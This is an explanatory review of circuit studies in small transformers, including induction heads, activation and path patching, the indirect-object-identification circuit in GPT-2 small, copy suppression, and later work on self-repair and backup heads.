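# Circuit studies of small transformers from 2022 to 2024, and how well their findings generalized

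## What a circuit study is and how this run of papers began

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Training sets a network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so the people who design the training procedure do not automatically know what the weights compute. In a circuit study, researchers choose one narrow behaviour of a trained network and look for the small set of internal parts that produces it.

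Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published a run of such studies on small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Two concern GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. One explains how the model picks the right name at the end of a sentence, and the other explains how it picks a year later than one already mentioned. Other studies analyzed a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, a tiny network that adds numbers modulo a prime, and a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Another automated part of the search for circuits.

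Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace circuit studies to a 2020 research programme in which Chris Olah and colleagues described vision networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Language models needed different tools because they have parts that those vision networks lack.

### The parts of a transformer

A reader who sees "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" expects "Mary" next. A language model receives this text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a score for every token that might come next.

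At each position, the model starts with a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) that encodes the token and its place in the sequence. This vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running sum at that position. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. The stream does no processing itself, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel between layers. Because the stream is a sum, a component in layer 2 can pass information directly to one in layer 9, and a researcher can estimate how much each component contributed to the output.

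After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Circuit studies often track the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a difference of 3 makes "Mary" about twenty times as likely as "John". Anything that raises both logits by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged.

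Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, and researchers label them by layer and number, counting from zero, so that 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Elhage and colleagues split a head into two parts that one can study separately:

- The query-key part determines where the head takes information from. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including it. The dot product of query and key is a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. A head "attends" to the positions with large weights.
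- The output-value part determines what the head copies. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, the head adds W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j to the residual stream at position i. W_V and W_O are learned matrices.

In the example, a head at the final "to" could put most of its attention on "Mary" (query-key) and write a vector that raises the logit of "Mary" (output-value).

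The other component in each layer is the MLP, a feed-forward block that transforms the information at each position separately. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless did most of their analysis on models with only attention heads, because they had had much less success in understanding MLPs. Many later circuit studies also describe mainly attention heads, partly for this reason.

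Heads in different layers can work in sequence, with the output of an earlier head feeding into the query, key or value of a later one. Changing the query or key shifts where the later head attends, while changing the value alters what it copies.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found a two-head sequence of this kind that completes repeated patterns in a two-layer model without MLPs. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where the tokenizer has split the surname into "Durs" and "ley", the model should continue with "ley". At every position, a previous-token head in the first layer writes information about the preceding token into the residual stream, so the residual stream at the first "ley" records that "Durs" came before it. The induction head in the second layer uses this information in its keys. Its query at the second "Durs" matches the key at the first "ley", so it attends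 to that position and copies "ley", which raises the logit of "ley" as the next token.

The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occur together in ordinary text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The definition doesn't specify how the head does this, so researchers can apply it to large models whose weights are too complicated to interpret.

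Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers over the course of training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. Later studies found induction heads in several circuits, sometimes in a role other than copying the next token.

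### What counts as a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the task of completing the Mary and John sentence, which they named indirect object identification (IOI). They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are terms in its computation, such as attention heads, and whose edges are connections from one node's output to another's input. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

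To run a circuit by itself, they ablate every node outside it, replacing those nodes' outputs with something uninformative, and then read off the logits. The circuit is faithful to the extent that its output matches the full model's. These circuits are coarser than those Olah described in 2020, whose nodes are features (meaningful directions in the network's internal space) rather than whole components.

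The result depends on what one puts in place of the missing outputs, and there are three common choices.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they removed that average.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant. For example, if a head's output always represents a name, but the name differs between sentences, the average still indicates a name but not which one.

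Resampling ablation replaces a component's output with its output on one other input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) preferred it for most of their experiments in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that replacing outputs with zeros or averages pushes the model into internal states that no real input would produce.

### Activation patching

Resampling is one case of activation patching, a more general technique that copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure for this, which goes as follows in the running example.

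1. Choose a comparison sentence, for instance "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".
2. Run the model on the comparison sentence and store the output of every component.
3. Run the model on the original sentence, but overwrite the output of one component with the stored one.
4. Measure the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

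If the logit difference falls, the component carried something the prediction depended on. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. The reverse, denoising, copies an activation from a run on the original sentence into a run on the comparison sentence to test whether it is sufficient to restore the preference for "Mary".

Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose component C produces the right output only if both A and B supply their part. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds all three components. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still wrong, and only C shows up. If C needs just one of A and B, noising A has no effect because B still supplies what C needs, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. Transformers contain both arrangements. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the usual heads are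 missing, so a component can look unimportant under noising and still be mainly responsible for the behaviour in a normal run. Denoising can miss the earlier steps of a computation, because a component late in the model has already received their results and patching it alone can restore the behaviour.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes one component and lets the effect spread through every later layer, so it cannot tell apart a head that acts on the output directly and one that acts through another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to distinguish the two. It needs a single head as the sender and, as the receiver, either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream.

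1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the comparison sentence, and store all activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again. Hold every attention head at its stored original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the comparison run. Recompute the MLPs.
3. In this run, record the value that arrives at the receiver. Since all other heads are frozen, the sender can have influenced it only through the residual stream and the MLPs.
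4. Run the original sentence a last time with only the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything after it recompute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

They averaged the result for each path over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A large drop means that the connection matters. Starting from the logits, they could find the heads that write the answer, then the heads that feed those, and so on back towards the input.

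Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Consider a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add to the residual stream. Its output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x occurs four times, once for each path from input to output, and each occurrence can get its own copy:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

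To test the hypothesis that f₁ does not use what f₀ computes, researchers set x₃ to the comparison input and the other three to the original. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same. The average size of the change in output measures how much the hypothesis leaves unexplained, and dividing it by the change under a baseline hypothesis gives a percentage.

Their first test case was the induction head in a two-layer attention-only model. They stated the textbook account as a set of paths in which the query and value come straight from the token and the key comes only from the previous-token head. This account scored 28.2%, on a scale where 0% means that the hypothesis does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant and 100% means that it reproduces the model's loss on every example. Allowing the induction heads to also read the same tokens through the other first-layer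 heads raised the score to 48.6%. The textbook account is correct but omits much of what these heads do on ordinary web text.

### Why the comparison input matters

Patching finds the components that respond to the difference between two inputs, so it misses those that respond only to what the inputs share. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a list of comparison sentences for the IOI task. The table adapts their list to the running example.

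| Comparison sentence | Difference from "Mary and John … John" | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Bob | New names, same pattern | Where the model represents which names occur |
| Mary and John … Mary | The other person gives the drink | Both the identity and the position of the right answer |
| John and Mary … Mary | Names exchanged throughout | The identity of the right answer, but not its position |
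| Mary and John … Alice | No name occurs twice | The fact that a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All names new, none repeated | All components that take part in the task |

The IOI team learned this from a mistake, which they describe in a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small*. They first computed their averages for mean ablation over IOI sentences. Every such sentence repeats a name, so the average output of a head that detects repetition still indicated that some name was repeated. Ablating these heads had little effect, although they were part of the mechanism. The team then switched to sentences with three unrelated names, like the one in the last row of the table, and averaged within each sentence template so that the grammar at every position stayed fixed.

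For the same reason, a patching result holds for the sentences in the dataset but may not hold for others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore include the dataset in their definition of the behaviour.

### The usual workflow

Conmy and colleagues reviewed several of these projects and described their shared routine. Researchers first pick a behaviour, write a set of prompts that brings it out, and choose a metric. For IOI the metric is the logit difference; for the task with years it is the total probability of later years minus that of the rest. Next they choose the units of the explanation, which can be whole heads and MLPs, the separate query, key and value inputs of each head, or single neurons. They may also distinguish between token positions. Then they patch, usually from the output backwards, and discard every component and connection that makes little difference to the metric.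 They repeat the procedure with other prompts or finer units until they are satisfied.

This leaves a diagram of parts, and finding out what each part does takes more work, such as inspecting where a head attends or checking which tokens its output promotes. Heimersheim and Nanda advise exploring with comparison sentences that differ very little, since these show what each component responds to, and testing the finished circuit on a broad set.

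All of this requires access to the weights and many runs of the model, which favours small models that anyone can download. Elhage and colleagues had begun with one- and two-layer models because GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, has 96 layers. The IOI team chose GPT-2 small, which is larger than those toy models, to see whether the method could work in a real language model, whose many other behaviours could interfere.

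They also chose the task deliberately. IOI has a clear right answer and a simple rule for finding it, which is to pick the name that has occurred only once. Such a task probably needs discrete steps, so the model is more likely to have distinct parts for them. It is also easy to generate from templates, and each prompt has an obvious counterpart for patching. The team called this "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good, and wrote that IOI is probably unrepresentative of how hard interpretability is in general. The choice was reasonable for a first attempt, but success on these tasks is weak evidence about behaviours that depend on many small statistical associations, and the team suspected that most language model behaviours do.

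### Dates, people and tools

The run began with two papers from the AI company Anthropic, the mathematical framework (22 December 2021) and the induction-head paper (8 March 2022). Neel Nanda, a co-author of both, then left the company. In August 2022 he and Tom Lieberum posted a first analysis of a network that learns modular addition. They and others expanded the analysis into a full paper in January 2023. Kenneth Li and colleagues released the Othello paper in October 2022. It relied heavily on probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations.

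The IOI paper appeared in November 2022, too late for either of these projects to have followed from it. There was some influence in the other direction, since Wang and colleagues likened their mean ablation to a correction that Nanda and Lieberum had used. The studies that built on IOI came in 2023, with the docstring circuit in February and the greater-than circuit and Conmy and colleagues' automated search in the spring.

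Much of this work came out of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California, where most of the IOI authors were based. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau et al., 2022), published on 27 October 2022, invited applications for a programme in which a larger group would work on such explanations in parallel. Redwood Research ran it for the first time in the winter of 2022–23, and the greater-than study grew out of it. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak found the docstring circuit while in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors.

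A small, overlapping group of researchers did this work. Alexandre Variengien worked on both IOI and greater-than, Arthur Conmy on IOI and the automated search, and Heimersheim on docstrings and the automated search. The similarity between the studies' methods is therefore not evidence that separate groups arrived at them independently.

The circuit studies also shared software. Nanda says in the TransformerLens documentation that he wrote the library because he was frustrated with the open-source tools for looking inside models after he left Anthropic. He modelled its main features on Anthropic's tool Garcon. The library lets a user load a model such as GPT-2 small, store its internal activations and overwrite them during a run. The IOI team used it under its original name, EasyTransformer, and added their own functions. The greater-than team used rust-circuit, Redwood's library for rewriting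 computational graphs.

Other groups applied the same methods to more small tasks, describing circuits for gendered pronouns and for three-letter acronyms in GPT-2 small. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also mentions a circuit for continuing sequences. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations into units finer than a head or an MLP.

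## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues described an IOI circuit made up of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes by function. They believed their study was the largest attempt at the time to trace a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. They presented the paper at ICLR 2023, but the abstract in the conference listing gives 28 heads. This is probably an earlier count, because they used the same abstract for a workshop in 2022.

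### The task

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first clause names two people and the second repeats one of them. In the paper's terms, the repeated name is the subject (S) and the other name is the indirect object (IO). Five positions matter for the circuit: "Mary" (IO), the first "John" (S1), the word after it (S1+1, here "went"), the second "John" (S2) and the final "to" (END).

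Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each name, place and object is a single token, so each position has the same role in every sentence from a template. Each template also has a version with the first two names swapped. Without these versions, the right answer would always be the second name, and a model could succeed using position alone.

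Path patching and mean ablation both use comparison sentences built from the same templates, but with three unrelated names, so these sentences have no single right answer.

Across 100,000 IOI sentences, the mean logit difference between the right and the wrong name was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher in 99.3% of the sentences. It gave that name an average probability of only 49% because other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The study examines why "Mary" scores higher than "John", but not why the model predicts a name at all.

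The circuit roughly follows a simple procedure for solving the task, discarding any name that occurs twice and outputting the remaining name.

### One sentence from start to finish

On the example sentence, the main part of the circuit works like this:

1. At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) attend to the first "John" and write information about its position into the residual stream.
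2. At "went", two previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) record that the preceding token was "John".
3. Two induction heads (5.5 and 6.9), active at the second "John", use that record to find "went". Their output adds to the information about where the first "John" stands.
4. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and copy the information that has collected there.
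5. Three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), also at "to", read this information through their queries. It steers their attention away from "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.
6. Two negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) attend to "Mary" as well, but they lower its logit. The reduction is too small to change the model's answer.

Besides these 15 heads, the circuit includes three (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) that resemble duplicate-token and induction heads but spread their attention more widely. It also includes eight backup name movers, which contribute little unless the name movers are removed.

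### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues found these parts in reverse order, starting with path patching from each head directly to the logits at END. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Few other heads had a large direct effect.

The three heads that favour the right name put 0.59 of their attention on it on average. Over 500 sentences, the more one of these heads attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). This suggests that the heads copy whichever name they attend to, but a correlation on IOI sentences does not establish that they copy names in general.

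The copy score tests this more directly. The researchers took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's output-value matrix to get what the head would write if it attended only to that name. They converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five. For all three name movers, it was in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the matrix. These heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head, so they suppress names about as reliably as the name movers copy them.

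The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". The name movers' values already appeared to be copies of the input tokens. Their keys at "Mary" probably contained little about the task, because "Mary" comes before "John" is repeated and each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The researchers therefore turned to the queries at END, and path patching into these queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once shifted part of the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

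### The token signal and the position signal

The S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention (0.51 on average) on the second "John". They could be passing on the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John"), which Wang and colleagues call the token signal, or the place where it first occurred ("avoid the second name in the sentence"), which they call the position signal.

To separate the token signal from the position signal, the researchers built altered sentences that change one and keep the other. Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". This still repeats "John", so the token signal is the same, but the first "John" is now where "Mary" was. Replacing both names with random ones in the same pattern keeps the position signal, but the token signal no longer matches either name in the original sentence. The researchers ran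 the model on the altered sentences, copied the output of the S-inhibition heads into a run on the original sentence, and measured the logit difference in that run.

| Token signal | Position signal unchanged | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged ("John") | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted ("Mary") | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model preferred "John". Inverting the position signal alone was enough for this, while inverting the token signal alone only halved the logit difference. The six results nearly fit a sum of two separate effects:

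logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. S_tok is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted token signal. The formula gives the position signal more than twice the weight of the token signal, and its mean error is 7% of the baseline logit difference.

Exactly what information these heads pass on is still unclear. Patching in their outputs from sentences with a longer opening, but the same distance between the two occurrences of "John", barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56). This suggests that the heads pass on a relative distance, something like "the same name appeared this many tokens ago".

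### Where the signals come from

The S-inhibition heads barely attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Path patching into their values at the second "John" identified four such heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after it, as induction heads typically do. Path patching into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 then identified the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

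Wang and colleagues checked these roles outside the IOI task by giving the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the preceding token more than any other heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three at attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five at attending to the token after that occurrence. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also raised the logit of the token they attended to, which the definition of an induction head also requires.

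Patching altered position information into the duplicate-token and induction heads produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching in a different name at the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. These early heads therefore supply the position signal but not the token signal. The token signal may come straight from the second "John", since the S-inhibition heads attend to that position.

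In this circuit, a later head uses the induction heads' output as a pointer to an earlier position. If the induction heads only completed the pattern, they would raise the logit of "went" at the second "John", because "went" followed the first "John". The researchers did not work out how the output encodes the pointer. They also skipped a planned check of the duplicate-token heads' weights, which would have tested whether these heads match identical tokens and copy positional information.

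### The backup heads

Several classes contain more than one head that seem to have the same function. To check that they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they knew about. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse.

To find out why, the researchers repeated the path patching in the damaged model. Heads with a small direct effect in the intact model now had a large one. The negative name movers lowered the correct name's logit less, and one of them, head 10.7, even began to raise it. From the heads that now raised the logit difference, the researchers chose eight that belonged to no other class and changed it by more than 2%, a cutoff they described as arbitrary. They called these heads backup name movers.

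The eight backup heads are grouped by how they respond to an ablation, and their behavior in the intact model varies. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 prefers the first "John" and copies it, while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

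Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit with three criteria. Let M be the full model and C the circuit, which runs with every attention head outside it mean-ablated. F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference over IOI sentences, and F(M) is the full model's, which is 3.56. C∖K is the circuit with a set of heads K also ablated.

Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model:

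|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The result was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56. This is the basis for the statement that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms and either one is sufficient. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful, but it would fail as soon as someone ablated that mechanism, while the model would carry on with the other. The circuit and the model should therefore respond similarly to the same damage:

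|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K ⊆ C.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test. The researchers tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small differences. They also ran a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to make the difference as large as possible. It found sets with an incompleteness score of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The faithfulness percentage is the same by coincidence.) One such set consists of heads 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2, which come from three different classes. These sets showed that the circuit was incomplete, but the researchers could not interpret them and so could not identify what was missing.

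Minimality asks whether the circuit contains unnecessary heads. For every head v in C, there should be some set K ⊆ C∖{v} for which the following difference is large:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The test first removes a set of other heads, K, because a redundant head may matter only once others are gone. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's 3.56 for some choice of K, but several heads barely met this threshold. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 made a difference only after the researchers had ablated all the name movers and negative heads, and even then ablating either one changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41. The data for this test also give the circuit's logit difference, F(C), as 2.62, which would be 74% of the model's performance rather than 87%.

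The paper compares the circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which omits the backup heads, the negative heads and the three heads with less focused attention. The simpler circuit matched the model more closely than the full circuit did, with a faithfulness score of 0.1, but it was less complete. Knocking out random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to show this, because it hurt the simpler circuit much more than the model. In the greedy search, both circuits did about equally badly.

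The smaller circuit can be more faithful because F is an average in which opposite errors cancel. Ablating both negative heads raised the full circuit's logit difference to 4.07, above the model's own 3.56. A circuit that omits some helpful heads and some harmful ones can therefore come close to the model's value by accident. High faithfulness on this metric is weak evidence that a circuit has the right parts, and the completeness test is more informative.

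### Sentences designed to mislead the model

If GPT-2 small identifies the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name should make errors more likely. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short unrelated sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", after the two people are introduced and before John gives something away. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

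| Sentences | Mean logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control shows that not every additional sentence worsens the model's performance. The prediction was correct but easy to make, and the researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

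The result also shows that the simple procedure is incomplete. When both names occur twice, discarding the repeated names leaves nothing to output, yet the model still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of the sentences. The researchers noticed that in these sentences the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second mention of "Mary", which never happens in the sentences they used to find the circuit, but they did not analyse this further.

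### What the study left unexplained

The study's largest gap is that it does not identify what the MLPs contribute. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads because only these move information between positions, and they left all twelve MLPs intact whenever they ran the circuit. Ablating one MLP at a time had little effect, except that ablating the first reversed which name the model ranked higher. Ablating the other eleven together also reversed the ranking, giving a logit difference of −1.1. The 87% figure therefore measures the performance of 26 heads plus every MLP.

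The researchers also said that they did not know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and that they had not studied layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each component reads it. They examined only GPT-2 small closely, although a first look at GPT-2 medium suggested more complex behaviour.

"Interpretability in the Wild" made two guesses that led to further research. It speculated that negative name movers help the model hedge, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. It also proposed that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero so that the network cannot rely on any single one.

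### Why some heads lower the right answer

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7, which consistently lowers the right answer in the IOI task, and found that it usually helps on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", because words that have occurred once tend to occur again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers call this copy suppression. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the sentence, so 10.7 suppresses it even though it is the right answer.

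Part of the evidence comes from the weights. When head 10.7 attends to a token, it should lower that token's logit in particular, and for 84.70% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the token's logit is among the ten that the head lowers most. When the model is about to predict a token, the head should attend to an earlier occurrence of it. In a simplified setting, the query for a predicted token matched that token's own key better than any other for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

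To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues replaced 10.7 with a reduced version that can only suppress copies. For each earlier token, it keeps only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. It does this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model currently predicts most strongly, and uses an average for the rest. They compared the resulting predictions with the model's own, using KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another):

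share explained = 1 − D(reduced head) / D(head ablated)

The result was 76.9%. This is broader support than a circuit score on templates, because it covers the head's direct effect on the output over general text. It does not show what determines how strongly the head acts in a given context.

It is less certain why training produces such heads. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence more than other heads do, which fits the idea that these heads hedge. They also considered that negative heads may form to correct early layers that copy too readily. They had no experiment that could decide between the two explanations.

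### How the circuit survives damage

Copy suppression also helps explain the surprising result of removing the name movers. Without these heads, nothing predicts "Mary" as strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. Researchers now call any such compensation by later components self-repair. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, added up the resulting changes in the direct effects of all later heads, and found that the two negative heads made up 39% of the total.

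The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers are absent. Most backup heads hardly changed when the researchers removed the part of the name movers' output that points towards the logit of "Mary". They must therefore respond to some other, still unidentified part of that output, rather than detecting "Mary" as a prediction in the residual stream.

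*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar difference in another model, Pythia-410M. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As the experimenters removed ten of them one by one, the backup response grew and copy suppression almost disappeared. When they cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, copy suppression still weakened, but the backup heads did not compensate. The two forms of repair therefore seem to depend on different routes through the model.

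#### Was dropout the cause?

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and ablated one layer at a time. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally reduce the logit of the model's top prediction, reduced it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

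McGrath and colleagues concluded that they had disproved the dropout hypothesis. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but they studied a different model and ablated whole layers on a different task, so dropout may still have played a part in GPT-2 small. In the comments on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a video discussion with three of the IOI authors, one commenter described tests on GPT-Neo, a model of similar size that reportedly had no dropout either. Some of its attention heads also compensated for others, but to a lesser extent. This is informal evidence from a few heads, but it is consistent with dropout strengthening self-repair without being necessary for it.

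Dropout may also affect how layers interact. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer has just written, even with nothing ablated. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. The researchers suggested dropout as a possible reason but did not test this by training models with and without it.

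#### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined the phenomenon across several model families on general text. They compared the loss of a head's direct effect on the right token's logit with the actual change in that logit:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed such repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model predicted better without the head. The near-perfect compensation for the name movers is therefore unusual.

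Some of it comes from layer normalization and requires no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. A head that contributes strongly to the right answer tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The new factor S′ is then smaller than S, which enlarges everything that remains:

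Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

When S is larger than S′ and the original logit is positive, the first term is positive and offsets part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they considered the number only a rough indication. A few neurons in late MLPs offset another part of the loss. They normally counteract the head, and they do so less when it is removed. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

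Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name movers of the IOI circuit copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. When given the residual stream that the regular name movers read, the backup heads also began to copy names. Plausibly, both groups respond to the same cue, and the regular name movers normally act first and remove it. Rushing and Nanda relate this to the iterative inference hypothesis, according to which each layer refines a draft of the answer. If one head fails to make a correction, a later head can make it. They present this as speculative, and note that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have such substitutes.

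#### Standby parts or constant opposition

Two papers from 2026 describe the IOI circuit's backup heads differently. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as dormant. In its tests, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

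Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in any measurement that considers one component at a time in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are absent. A randomly chosen backup head from the original list ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The top of the ranking also included heads that are not on the list, which is unsurprising because the list's cutoff was arbitrary. When they added the heads they found to a circuit without backups, its incompleteness score fell from 0.47 to 0.24. The method needs a known set of primary heads, so it can extend a circuit but cannot find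 one from scratch.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent backups are active all along. Instead of removing a signal completely, they weakened it in steps. At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at λ = 0 the difference between the two possible answers is gone, and at λ = −1 it is reversed. They then measured how much a later component r contributes to the right answer at each step. A standby component should stay at its resting level until the signal is weak enough and only then respond. A component that always opposes the signal should change steadily, along a straight line:

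E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ, with γ_r < 0

In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the study's intervention could reach followed such a line, all with a negative slope. The study's main evidence comes from larger models judging whether statements are true or false, where 68 of 81 components fit such a line.

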